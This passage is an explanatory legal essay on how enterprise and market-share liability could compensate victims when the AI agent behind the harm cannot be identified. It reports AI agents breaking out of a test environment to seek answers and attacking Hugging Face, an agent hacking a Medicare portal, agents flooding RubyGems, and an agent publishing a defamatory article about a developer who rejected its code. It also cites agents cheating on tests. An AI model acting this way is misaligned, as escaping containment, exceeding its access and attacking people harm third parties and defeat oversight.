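# Enterprise and market-share liability for harm by an AI system that cannot be identified

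## What can be unknown when an AI system causes harm

Enterprise liability and market-share liability are rules of tort law, which lets people who suffer harm claim compensation from whoever caused it. Both rules can help victims who cannot prove everything a court normally requires about who caused their harm. Two proposals for AI draw on them. Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, argued that the firms that together built a system should be jointly liable when nobody can tell what went wrong in it. The other proposal draws on Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), a drug case in which California's Supreme Court divided a loss among the firms that might have supplied the drug, according to their market shares.

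An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions on computers instead of only answering questions. Suppose one gets into a small clinic's server and deletes the patient records, and the clinic loses $100,000 in repairs and cancelled appointments. Investigators can tell from traces on the server that an AI agent did it, but not whose agent it was. Three developers, A, B and C, sell models capable of doing this, and any of them could have supplied the one used.

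### What the clinic must prove

Suppose the clinic sues A. It has to prove factual causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened but for something A did or supplied. It also has to prove either fault, such as carelessness in testing the model, or a defect, meaning that A's product was less safe than the law requires. Finally, it needs an identified defendant that a court can order to pay, which must be a person or firm and not the agent itself. Vladeck points out that in the lawsuits over the da Vinci surgical robot, no claimant argued that the robot was liable; they all sued the people and companies behind it. He thought existing law was adequate as long as machines remain tools, because anyone who helped shape a tool's decisions is potentially responsible for what it does.

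A civil court usually asks whether a claim is more likely true than not. If nothing distinguishes developers A, B and C, the chance that each supplied the model is about one in three. The clinic can therefore sue each of them in turn and lose every time, even though one of them certainly supplied the model that wiped its server.

Strict liability, which is liability without proof that the defendant was careless, does not solve the clinic's problem. A strictly liable developer pays only for the harm its own model does, and the clinic still cannot show whose model it was. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, claimants would have to show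 carelessness in a firm's testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

If more than one firm is liable, the court must also decide how to divide the damages. Suppose it assigns 50% of the responsibility to A, 30% to B and 20% to C, and C is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the clinic can collect the whole $100,000 from A, which must then seek contributions from the others. C can't pay, so its $20,000 share falls on A and B. Under several liability, each firm owes only its own share, so the clinic collects $50,000 from A and $30,000 from B, and bears the remaining $20,000 itself.

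### Four kinds of ignorance

AI cases often involve a developer, who trains the model, a deployer, who builds it into a service, and an operator, who is running it when the harm occurs. One firm may fill all three roles, or three unrelated parties may each fill one. The information a victim lacks may concern any of them.

In a variation of the clinic's case, the clinic knows which system caused the deletion. The agent was a scheduling assistant bought from a deployer, who built it on A's model and added a database connector from a software supplier. The clinic can identify every firm, but nobody can work out whether the deletion began in the model, the deployer's instructions or the connector. This problem, the unknown part, is the one Vladeck's proposal addresses. A court can sometimes use ordinary inference to find fault without identifying the part. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel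 University, gives Axios the example of an autonomous car that runs a red light, where the event alone may be enough to establish fault without anyone examining the software. That inference is easiest when one company is responsible for the whole car, and weaker against any one of three suppliers who can each blame the other two.

In the original version of the case, the maker is unknown. The clinic knows what kind of AI system caused the damage and has a short list of firms that could have supplied it. This situation is the closest to Sindell.

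Now suppose A confirms from its own records that the model was A's, but the account behind the agent belongs to someone who gave a false name, so the operator is anonymous. The clinic has a defendant it can find, though perhaps not the right one. A may have tested its model with care, and the operator may have ordered the deletion. Whether A should pay anyway depends on what developers owe to the victims of other people's misuse. Spreading the loss over B and C would make no sense, because the model is known to be A's.

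Finally, suppose that the traces disappeared along with the patient files. An AI agent may have deleted both, but a human intruder, a disgruntled employee or a failing disk may also be responsible. Neither proposal helps when the cause is unknown. Vladeck's rule requires a system whose builders can be held liable for it, and market-share liability requires a group of firms that very probably includes the one responsible. If the disk failed, a court that held A, B and C liable would make them pay for harm that no AI caused.

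### Three meanings of "enterprise liability"

Writers use the phrase "enterprise liability" for three different rules, and an argument for one of them often does nothing for another.

Enterprise liability, in its oldest and most general sense, is the principle that a business should bear the accident costs of its activity whether or not it was careless. A deployer whose scheduling assistant deletes a clinic's files would pay for the loss as a business expense, much as it pays for electricity. The principle helps a court decide what a known business owes, but it does not help identify the business.

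Courts often also use "enterprise liability" to mean industry-wide liability, under which separate, competing firms in one hazardous industry are jointly liable when the firm responsible is unknown. Under this rule, the clinic could demand the full $100,000 from any one of A, B or C, although two of the three had no connection with the loss.

Vladeck's proposal is narrower and is most clearly called common-enterprise liability. It would make the firms that together built one system jointly liable, regardless of fault, when nobody can tell what went wrong. In the clinic's case, the developer, the deployer and the connector's supplier would be liable, but A's competitors would not.

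### How often the source is really unknown

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents acted on other people's systems. Nobody has a reliable count, but we can ask of each one whether the victim could have identified the source if the developer had said nothing.

The closest case to the clinic's is the July intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack that an autonomous agent had carried out from end to end. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events, had brought in outside forensic specialists and had gone to the police, but it still did not know which model had powered the agent. Hugging Face might have identified the model alone with more time, but five days after the disclosure OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack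 during an internal test of their hacking ability, after breaking out of the test environment in search of the answers. Part of the causal account remained uncertain even then, because the two companies gave materially different accounts of how the agent got in, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

RubyGems, the package service for the Ruby programming language, was attacked in May and did not find out for months who was behind it. Agents submitted more than 2,000 packages over 11 and 12 May, and the service closed new sign-ups for four days. Observers at first misidentified the attack. Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* (2026) quoted a board member of Ruby Central, the organisation that runs the service, who called it a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign". Security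 companies could not see its purpose, because the packages were collecting public documents from British councils.

In September, outsiders used the public packages to identify the agents as OpenAI's (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*). Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, fifteen gave "oai" as the author, and an AI-text detector classed the samples as entirely AI-generated. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents were involved and said that their tasks had been benign (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*). RubyGems itself says that it cannot tell who wrote the packages.

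So a victim with skilled friends could have built only a weak case without OpenAI's help. Anyone can put "oai" in a package name, including someone who wants OpenAI to be blamed. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) is most convinced by the packages' similarity to agents that had earlier misused public wikis, since both fetched similar files using similar tricks. That similarity points to OpenAI only because OpenAI had already admitted that the wiki agents were its own, so the outsiders' best evidence also depended on a disclosure, though about a different incident.

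In the Australian case, the victim seems not to have known about the breach until OpenAI reported it. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had noted the incident internally by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff read the message the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness by 15 September. The timeline has no entry for the agency between the breach and the email. Its server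 logs may have held something useful, but there is no sign that anyone had a reason to look. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records. If the agent had deleted files, as in the clinic's case, Services Australia might have blamed a faulty disk until OpenAI contacted it.

OpenAI was both developer and operator in all three incidents, and it had records it could search. Less is known about "MJ Rathbun", an agent that submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used plotting library. When the volunteer maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected the code, the agent published an article accusing him of bias and gatekeeping. Shambaugh described it as an agent "of unknown ownership" in a post preserved by the AI Incident Database as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The operator came forward in mid-February but stayed anonymous. According to The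 Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he called the affair a "social experiment" and had rotated between models from several providers. If that is true, Shambaugh faces both an anonymous operator and an unknown maker. He could not have learned this much on his own, and he still has no one to name in a claim.

Four incidents are too few to estimate a rate, and the sample is skewed because these incidents were linked to AI through a confession or researchers' investigations. If nobody admits responsibility for an agent's break-in, it may well be recorded as spam or ordinary hacking, as the RubyGems flood was for months. The true number of untraceable cases is probably higher than the number on public record, but nobody knows by how much.

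### Why tracing is getting harder

Many services now run on several agents. A coordinating agent splits the user's request into pieces and passes them to specialist agents, which may come from other companies. In a student post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan examines how this affects a lawsuit. Suppose the clinic's assistant runs on A's model and hands a file clean-up to an agent from B, which then calls on an agent from C. The software put that combination together while it was running, and no human chose it. The deployer may not know which agents worked on its behalf, and most of the messages between them go unlogged.

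With an ordinary product, a claimant who does not know which component failed can get a list of the components. With an AI system there may be no such list, and the claimant may discover during the case that the maker of the failed component is also unknown. Legislation has not yet solved this problem. Since January 2026 a California statute, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But as Srinivasan observes, the statute does not settle which of three companies is liable when their agents cause harm together. She would require a log at every handoff and a verifiable identity for every agent.

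Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are a separate obstacle. When a customer uses a hosted model, the requests pass through the provider's computers, and the provider can keep a record of them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing records of its own agents' runs. The developer of an open-weight model has no such records of other people's use, because they run the copies on their own machines. Hugging Face could not tell whether its attacker had used a hosted model with the safeguards defeated or an open-weight model with no safeguards. For its own investigation, it chose an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, partly because the attack data would never leave its premises, and an attacker who runs a downloaded model gets the same privacy.

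Downloaded models also make it harder to say whose product did the harm. A business may customise an open model and run it on a cloud provider's computers, and Axios asks which of these parties should pay if the resulting agent injures another company. The clinic would have the more basic problem of finding out whose model was used. If A, B and C all publish their models for download, any of them can search its records in good faith, find no trace of the attack, and still be the firm whose model wiped the server.

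## Joint liability of the firms that built one system

Vladeck wrote *Machines Without Principals* with driverless cars in mind. Much of the essay argues that ordinary product liability can deal with them. His new rule applies only to accidents that product liability can't deal with, so its importance depends on how many of those there are.

### What ordinary product liability can do

Vladeck starts from a real accident, in which a Mrs Arnold hurried into a New Orleans street without looking and into the path of Mr Reuther's car. In 1957 a Louisiana appeal court ruled against her because it thought no human driver could have avoided hitting her. Vladeck replaces Mr Reuther with a driverless car and asks what she would have to prove.

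If driverless cars can generally stop within 12 feet, and this one detected Mrs Arnold at 15 feet and hit her anyway, it did worse than its competitors and she will probably win. If instead cars generally need 15 feet and this one detected her at 12, most other driverless cars would have hit her too. She then has to show that a car with a shorter stopping distance was feasible and worth the extra cost. That takes an engineer and an economist, and she may well lose for the ordinary reason that she has not shown that the car should have been better.

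A claimant can also win without knowing what went wrong. Toyota received some 60,000 complaints that its cars had suddenly accelerated. Engineers searched exhaustively but never isolated a defect. Toyota still agreed to a $1.3 billion settlement with owners for their economic losses, and an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million over a crash that injured the driver and killed a passenger. The jury applied *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), the principle that an accident can be evidence of what caused it. If one company's cars keep accelerating suddenly, a defect becomes a better explanation than thousands of drivers pressing the wrong pedal.

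Vladeck notes in a footnote that this inference holds only if the failure is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. A failure that has happened once and that nobody can explain probably doesn't qualify.

### The accidents left over

To illustrate such a failure, Vladeck again imagines Mrs Arnold in the road. The car's designers have programmed it to avoid hitting a person no matter what. It can swerve into a brick wall, which its passengers should survive, or brake hard and risk a collision with the car behind. Instead, it brakes gently and hits her. The mechanical parts all worked, so Vladeck rules out a manufacturing defect. A design claim would also be hard to win, because jurors have no settled expectations about such a situation and might even think that braking gently was sensible.

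Vladeck's example is too weak for his argument. American law defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's intended design, and this car departed from the instruction its designers cared about most. A court might well find a defect in the software, even if the brakes had none. Vladeck concedes that the cases in which nobody can reasonably infer a defect may be "the null set". He also expects the cars' own data to reveal a lot about most accidents.

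There may be more such cases with language-model agents than with cars. A log can record everything the clinic's scheduling assistant did without showing why the model issued the command to delete the files, and each of the three suppliers could say its part worked as specified. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) reports that many tort scholars have concluded that proving negligence or a defect will usually be infeasible when AI causes harm, because its decision-making is so opaque. If they are right, many cases will fall into the leftover category.

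Vladeck proposes strict liability for these accidents, with no reference to fault. He describes it as "court-compelled insurance". The usual justification for strict liability, that an activity is unusually dangerous, doesn't fit, since driverless cars will probably be safer than the cars they replace, so he gives four other reasons. First, people injured through no fault of their own should not bear a loss merely because its cause is unknown. Second, the builders can absorb the cost or spread it through their prices, so that the people who benefit from the new product help to pay for its accidents. Third, everyone saves the expense of litigating a question that can't be answered; he suspects that Toyota settled partly because even winning every case would have cost more. Fourth, he thinks a predictable rule would encourage innovation better than an uncertain search for fault.

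The first two reasons support enterprise liability in the general sense, for explained and unexplained accidents alike, which is broader than he wants. A pedestrian whose accident the experts fully understand may be just as innocent, and her loss is just as easy to spread. The four reasons also don't establish which firm should pay. Making the car's manufacturer pay for everything would satisfy all of them.

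### Why all the builders, and which ones

Under existing law Mrs Arnold would sue the manufacturer, which could then seek contributions from its suppliers. Vladeck thinks this right would often be useless, because a manufacturer that cannot say what failed has no grounds for a claim against anyone else and so bears the whole loss. Yet the parts most prone to undetectable failure, such as the sensors and the driving software, may come from other companies, which would have less reason to improve them if they never had to pay.

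His solution adapts the doctrine of "common enterprise", which the US Federal Trade Commission uses against groups of related companies engaged in fraud. Courts ask whether the companies share control, offices and officers, mix their funds and advertise together. If there is no real distinction between them, each is liable for what the others did.

Vladeck acknowledges that he is departing substantially from this doctrine. His companies need not be related, act jointly or have done anything wrong, so long as they work to a common end, such as designing and building a car. The existing doctrine, by contrast, extends liability from a proven wrongdoer to its associates. The precedent therefore gives him less support than the shared name suggests. Courts treat a web of fraudulent companies as one business because it effectively is one, but a car manufacturer and an independent maker of radar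 sensors are not. He can still fairly borrow the technique of holding a group liable without working out who did what.

Common-enterprise liability applies when the machine is known but its fault is not. It does not help a clinic that knows only that some AI agent got in, because the clinic can't say which firms built the agent. The limit appears in footnote 39, where Vladeck warns readers not to confuse his proposal with its "first-cousin", industry-wide liability. A federal court accepted industry-wide liability for makers of blasting caps in Hall v. du Pont, and California's Supreme Court rejected it in Sindell. Vladeck adds, in one sentence and without argument, that it "might be viable" for driverless vehicles too, if there were few manufacturers and it was hard to tell which had made the vehicle. Anyone who cites the essay for making competing developers pay together is relying on that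 sentence, not on the proposal.

### Three later versions

*Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (Chan 2022) extends the idea to medicine and would treat physicians, hospitals and the makers of clinical AI as one enterprise. Patients have trouble proving what went wrong with a medical machine. In one lawsuit over the da Vinci surgical robot, the court barred a physician experienced in robotic surgery from testifying because the physician knew too little about the system's technology, and the manufacturer won without a trial. Under Chan's proposal, patients would not have to divide responsibility among everyone who contributed to their treatment. But doctors and hospitals use the system and did not build it, so the members of this enterprise are linked by treating the patient rather than by making the product.

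Other proposals would hold one party liable instead of several. In *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, Price and Cohen (2023) would make hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries on their premises, partly because medical AI performs very differently from one place to another and hospitals can adapt and monitor it. Liability would shift to a developer that keeps the necessary information secret, which gives developers a more direct reason to disclose it than joint liability does. In *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, Sie (2025) objects to strict enterprise proposals in general, on the grounds that they treat tort law as a regulatory tool and stretch its principles too far.

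*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), a report by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies set up by the European Commission, proposed that firms should be jointly and severally liable if they cooperate, by contract or in a similar way, to provide parts of one "commercial and technological unit". The victim would have to show that at least one part caused the damage in a way that triggers liability, but not which part. Whether products form a unit would depend on how far the firms market them together, how much the parts depend on each other technically, and how specific the combination is.

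The group's example is a smart alarm that fails to alert the police to a burglary. One company made the alarm, a second made the smart-home system, a third installed it and a fourth runs the software platform. Contracts on joint operation and marketing link every company except the installer. If the owner can rule out the installer and any outside cause, she can sue the other three together and collect the full loss from any of them. The company that provides her internet connection stays outside the unit, even if a brief outage might have caused the failure, because a smart home can use any provider's connection. The provider would be part of the unit if the companies had sold its connection as part of the package.

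The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies argues in part that customers should not be worse off because four companies now share the work of making an alarm that a single manufacturer used to make. Otherwise, firms could split a product into pieces to obscure who caused what. This is a better argument for joint liability than any of Vladeck's four, because it explains why these particular firms should pay. But it covers fewer cases, and if Mrs Arnold's car really had no defect, the European rule would not help her, since no part of the car would have triggered liability.

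The most ambitious version came in March 2026 from Kyle Logue, a law professor. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would make manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of AI systems, regardless of fault. Three conditions justify this:

- The enterprise can prevent accidents more cheaply than anyone else whom liability could influence.
- Liability can't make consumers more careful. They misjudge risks, and their health and disability insurers don't charge them more for using dangerous AI products. Hanson and Logue (1990), in *First-Party Insurance Externality*, had used this insurance problem as an economic argument for enterprise liability long before modern AI.
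- The risk that remains falls on individuals here and there, so the enterprise can insure it and include the cost in the price.

Financial advice fails the last condition. A falling market hits every client at once, and an AI adviser liable without fault would be insuring outcomes it can't control. For financial advice, Logue would keep existing tort and fiduciary duties, with strict liability for failures to execute a transaction properly. The clinic's loss fits neither category well, because nobody was physically injured and a deleted database isn't a market loss. One agent deleting one clinic's files is an insurable accident, but a faulty model update that deleted the files of thousands of clinics on the same day would look more like a market crash.

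Logue sketches a federal statute modelled on workers' compensation, with scheduled benefits, decisions by an agency and no state tort claims for the harms it covers. Vladeck wanted to keep these cases in court, because no-fault car insurance had not cut costs as its supporters expected. Under the statute, a victim would not need to find the faulty part but might still need to identify the system. None of the three conditions determines who pays when the enterprise is unknown, and workers' compensation ordinarily starts from a known employer. Much would depend on how a legislature raised the money. The American scheme for childhood vaccine injuries, which Vladeck mentions as related to his own proposal, pays from a fund financed by a tax on vaccine sales. A similar fund for AI could in principle pay a victim who knew that an AI system was responsible but not whose it was.

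Geistfeld doubts that strict enterprise liability would help victims even when the enterprise is known. He argues that the standard argument for it leaves out how liability affects the cost of insuring against injury, and that the extra cost could harm the people the rule is meant to protect.

### Is any machine without a principal?

The title of Vladeck's essay refers to the law of agency, under which a principal, such as an employer, is liable for what an agent does on its behalf. An employer is generally not liable for what an employee does while pursuing their own purposes, which lawyers call a frolic. Vladeck applies this to HAL, the computer that kills its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL arguably stopped being anyone's agent when it defied its instructions.

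Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, calls it a fallacy that an AI system can go on a frolic, meaning a departure from its role that frees its principal from liability. She argues that people created AI systems to serve a function, and that the systems remain in that role even when they pursue it in a misaligned way. They also have no money, so if a court released the principal, the victim would have nobody to collect from. For Lior, the principals are whoever can best affect the system's actions through monitoring, supervision and guidance. Early in a technology's life that will often be the developer, and later more often the operator. If several parties share control, she would make them jointly and severally liable.

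Her claim that AI agents merely carry out purposes coded into them is doubtful as a description of trained models. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which nobody had assigned them to do. But her legal conclusion doesn't depend on that claim. Once OpenAI had disclosed its part, it was clear whose agents they were, even though they had disobeyed. The law can hold a machine's owner liable even when the machine's actions can't be explained.

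California's AB 316 has settled part of this question by ruling out the defence that an AI system acted autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with that defence (*AB 316 (Krell)*, 2025). As an example of an attempt, it cited Air Canada, which told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The airline had to pay a passenger $812.02. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that the bill would exclude all evidence of how an AI system had behaved. The final statute still allows evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

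That barely reduces the clinic's difficulty. The developer can still argue that the connector was to blame, and the clinic still has to prove every element of its claim. Vladeck's premise fails, but his problem remains, because the machine in his hard cases has several possible principals and a court can't tell which of them to hold liable. Lior's joint liability helps if the clinic can show who controlled the agent. Vladeck's version helps even when the clinic can't show this, but it includes firms that may have controlled nothing.

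### Suppliers with no sign of a defect

Joint and several liability falls hardest on component makers, which American law generally shields unless they took part in designing or making the finished product. Suppose the connector's supplier earned $300 from the clinic's assistant. It could have to pay the entire $100,000, although nobody has found anything wrong with the connector. It could seek contributions from the other firms, but Vladeck gives no formula for dividing a loss when there is no fault to compare. Equal shares would cost the supplier about $33,000. If shares followed revenue and it had earned 1% of the total, it would owe $1,000.

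Sharing liability also weakens the incentive to take care. If the supplier could spend $9,000 on a safeguard that would prevent $20,000 in expected losses, it should do so. But if it bears only a third of those losses, the safeguard saves it less than $7,000, and it would do better financially to leave the connector as it is.

The best reply is that the firms can settle this beforehand. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies argues that the firms are in the best position to control how their products interact and to agree on who pays for accidents. A contract could cap the supplier's share at $1,000 and require the safeguard, with all the firms sharing its cost. The victim has no chance to negotiate such terms. But the cap would bind only the firms, so the supplier would still depend on its partners being solvent.

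A large developer can also use its bargaining power to make a small supplier accept the whole risk. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, avoids this by making the developer of a frontier model alone strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The bill exempts deployers, integrators and toolmakers, and it voids contracts that force others to reimburse the developer. The connector's supplier would escape this strict liability, though a victim could still sue it for negligence. The bill would not help the clinic, whose loss is far from catastrophic, and it raises Vladeck's worry again about component makers who pay nothing when nobody can explain a failure.

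### Where the enterprise ends

It is harder to decide which firms belong to the enterprise when agents choose which other agents to work with while running. If the clinic's assistant hands the file clean-up to B's agent, which in turn uses C's agent, the assistant's developer may never have heard of C.

Vladeck's test gives no clear answer here. C did not help to build the assistant, so it shares no common end with the firms that did, unless the common end is the clean-up itself. In that case, the enterprise includes every company whose software took part, even for a fraction of a second. The factors from the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies are more useful, and they mostly point to leaving C out. Nobody marketed the agents together, and the assistant could have used a competitor's agent just as easily, so C resembles the internet provider in the alarm example. If a platform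 advertises a set of approved agents that work reliably together, the argument for treating them as one unit is much stronger.

The clinic could still have a remedy if C is left out. Lior's approach suggests holding the deployer liable for the whole chain, since it controlled whether its assistant could recruit outside agents. The deployer could then pursue B and C if its records showed what they had done. This amounts to ordinary liability of a known business for its agents, and it works only if the deployer can pay. If the deployer is small and uninsured, the clinic will want the assistant's developer in the enterprise as well, even though the developer had no say in choosing B or C.

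## Dividing the loss by market share

Common-enterprise liability does not help a clinic that knows only that the agent ran on a model from A, B or C. American courts have dealt with this problem, mostly in lawsuits over a single drug, and they developed their solution from an earlier case about a hunting accident.

### From two hunters to 200 drug companies

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), a Supreme Court of California case, two men hunting quail fired shotguns towards their companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. It came from one of the two guns, but nobody knew which, so the chance that each man had fired it was about 50%, not quite enough to meet the usual standard of proof. Both men had been careless, and the court thought it unfair that the victim should get nothing because he couldn't prove which of them had shot him. It required each man to prove that he hadn't caused the injury.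 Neither did, so each was liable for the whole loss.

A federal court in New York took a similar approach to a whole industry in *Hall v. EI Du Pont De Nemours & Co., Inc* (1972). Blasting caps, which set off larger explosive charges, had injured children across the country, and the manufacturers had put no warnings on the individual caps. Six companies made up almost all of the American industry. They had followed a common safety standard and left some of their safety work to a trade association, so the court reasoned that they controlled the risk jointly. If the children could show that one of the six had probably made the caps, each company would have to prove that it had not made them. The court warned that this might be unreasonable in an industry with countless small producers. The same limit applies to Vladeck's suggestion that industry-wide liability might suit driverless cars.

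The Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned such an industry. About 200 companies had made diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages. Daughters exposed to it before birth could develop cancer ten or more years later. All the companies used the same formula, and pharmacists dispensed whichever brand they had in stock. By the time Judith Sindell fell ill, she could not find out who had made her mother's pills.

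The court would not apply the hunters' rule as it stood, because it was possible that none of the five companies in the appeal had made those pills. It also rejected industry-wide liability because there were too many manufacturers, Sindell had not alleged that they delegated safety work to a trade association, and the government had largely set the standards they followed.

The court looked at how much each company had sold instead of counting companies. Sindell said that Eli Lilly and five or six others had made 90% of the DES on the market. If so, there was a 90% chance that one of them had supplied her mother. The court held that a claimant who sues the makers of a "substantial share" of the market can recover from each of them in proportion to its own share. A company can avoid liability by proving that it couldn't have made the pills that caused the harm, a defense lawyers call exculpation.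 One had already done so by showing that it started making DES only after Sindell was born. The court expected that, over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had done. Three of the seven judges dissented, mainly because a company might have to pay a claimant it had probably never harmed.

### Who bears the missing shares

The court had not said what happens to the shares of companies that the claimant doesn't sue. Suppose the defendants together hold 60% of the market, and one of them holds 20%. If they must cover the whole of a $100,000 loss, that company pays about $33,000 instead of $20,000. Washington's Supreme Court used this example to criticise the California rule (Zitzer and Ginsberg, 1991, *Illinois Rejects Market Share Liability*).

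In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the Supreme Court of California adopted several liability. The company therefore pays $20,000, and the claimant does not recover the $40,000 attributed to absent companies. The court reasoned that under joint liability, a company's payment would depend more on its wealth than on the likelihood that it had done the harm. The court also refused to let claimants use market shares to sue for fraud, because fraud requires proof of what a particular company knew. The clinic therefore couldn't use the doctrine to claim that some unidentified developer had lied about its safety tests.

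In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989), the New York Court of Appeals departed further from ordinary causation. It faced nearly 500 DES cases and knew that Californian litigants had spent years trying to measure local markets before settling on national figures, so it adopted a national market from the start. A company's payments would then no longer match the harm its pills had done in New York, so the court based liability on the risk each company had created for the public at large. Under this rule, a company that sold DES for use in pregnancy must pay its share even if it can prove that its pill didn't harm the claimant. Otherwise, the court said, a company could escape liability just because its pills were easier to recognise.

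Wisconsin let juries assess the risk that each company had created, with market share as one consideration. Washington presumed that the companies had equal market shares and allowed each to prove that its share was smaller. Missouri, Iowa and Illinois rejected such remedies.

The New York court called DES "a singular case", and claimants have succeeded in extending the doctrine to few other kinds of product. Allen Rostron, a law professor who had represented claimants in lawsuits against the gun industry, counted five in *Beyond Market Share Liability* (2004): mineral spirits, a petrol additive, a childhood vaccine, blood-clotting proteins and asbestos brake pads. Page (2019) adds in *Write This Down* that state courts which declined to adopt the doctrine often left the matter to legislatures, and that federal courts would not assume a state had adopted it. A claimant harmed by an AI system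 could expect the same response in a state without a precedent.

### European answers

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies describes three rules that European legal systems apply when a victim can't tell which of several possible causes did the harm. Under the first, nobody is liable, and the clinic gets nothing. Under the second, the majority view, everyone who might have caused the harm is jointly and severally liable, and the clinic can collect the full $100,000 from A, B or C. Under the third, found in some newer approaches, each party pays according to the probability that it caused the harm. If nothing distinguishes the three developers, each owes about $33,000.

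Liability by probability resembles market-share liability but can consider more evidence. Suppose the intruder's methods resemble those of agents built on B's model, and a court thinks it 50% likely that B supplied the intruder's model. B would owe $50,000, whatever its share of the market.

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies concluded in finding 25 that victims of AI should usually still have to prove what caused their harm. Finding 26 would let courts relax this requirement after weighing factors such as how likely it is that the technology contributed to the harm and how far anyone can trace its workings afterwards. This could help the clinic show that an AI agent, and not a failing disk, deleted its records, but it would help much less in showing whose agent it was.

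### Lior's case for applying the doctrine to AI

Lior wrote in 2024 that market-share liability had been rejected or "simply underexplored" for AI, and argued that it could be very useful. A few giant companies dominate the industry, so a claimant could bring most of the market into court. Their models rely on similar methods. Some harms may surface only years later, as with DES, and she gives AI-assisted gene editing as an example. The threat of paying for untraceable harm would also encourage companies to document and track their products.

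Delayed harm is the closest parallel. When a patient falls ill decades after a gene edit, the developer may have closed and the hospital may have discarded its records. The clinic can start investigating on the day its files disappear, but it can't identify the maker because the agent left too few traces. The Supreme Court of California thought the drug companies had helped to create the lack of proof by selling a drug with delayed effects. The clinic could make a similar argument about a developer that released a capable agent with no means of tracing it, although the person who hid behind the agent is more to blame.

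Lior also suggests that companies that learn from each other's products and work to the same safety standards all bear some moral responsibility when a flawed product reaches the market. This is the weakest part of her case. Both the Supreme Court of California and the New York Court of Appeals refused to hold drug companies liable for imitating each other, since companies in every industry do so. But market-share liability doesn't need this argument, because it can rest on what each company did wrong and how much of the product it sold.

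### Would AI models qualify?

Courts generally look for four conditions:

- The products are fungible, meaning so alike that each unit carries the same risk.
- The claimant can prove that this type of product caused the harm.
- The claimant can't identify the maker, through no fault of their own.
- There are usable data on market shares.

Many market-share claims have failed because courts found that the products were not fungible. Zitzer and Ginsberg report that New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to treat a childhood vaccine as fungible because American manufacturers made it in two different ways. An Ohio court reached the same conclusion about asbestos, which was used in 2,000 to 3,000 kinds of product. AI models differ from each other far more than two versions of a vaccine do.

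Rostron argues that courts have confused three meanings of "fungible". Products may be interchangeable in use, physically indistinguishable, or equally risky. The first two help explain why a victim can't identify the maker, but only equal risk matters for dividing the loss by market share. AI models are often interchangeable in use. MJ Rathbun's operator, for example, said he had switched between several providers' models.

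Their risks are less likely to be equal. Developers use different training and safeguards, and one company may sell several models that behave differently. If testers found, for example, that one developer's agents cheated on 1% of their tasks and another's on 60%, a court could hardly presume equal risk. Cheating in a test is only a proxy for legal harm, however, because a model that often takes forbidden shortcuts may never break into a server, and one that rarely misbehaves may do great damage when it does.

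To meet the second condition, the clinic must prove that an AI agent did the damage and also have a legal complaint against every developer it wants to hold liable. Both hunters had been careless, and Sindell accused every drug company of failing to test DES and warn about it. If only C neglected its safeguards, A and B have done nothing wrong, and their market shares are irrelevant. Rostron accepts that no method of dividing the loss can help when only one or a few manufacturers' products have the defect. The need for a complaint against every developer may be a greater obstacle for the clinic than fungibility. The clinic would do better to complain of something that all three did, such as releasing agents that could break into servers and that nobody could trace. A court would still have to agree that this was careless or made the models defective.

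The third condition is easier to meet, provided the clinic has kept its own logs and asked the developers for theirs. If the developers' records identify the model, the case becomes an ordinary claim against one company. OpenAI's disclosures about Hugging Face and RubyGems would have done that.

### What counts as a share of the market

The court in Sindell could at least define market share by the amount of DES each company had sold to prevent miscarriages, but every obvious measure for AI is flawed.

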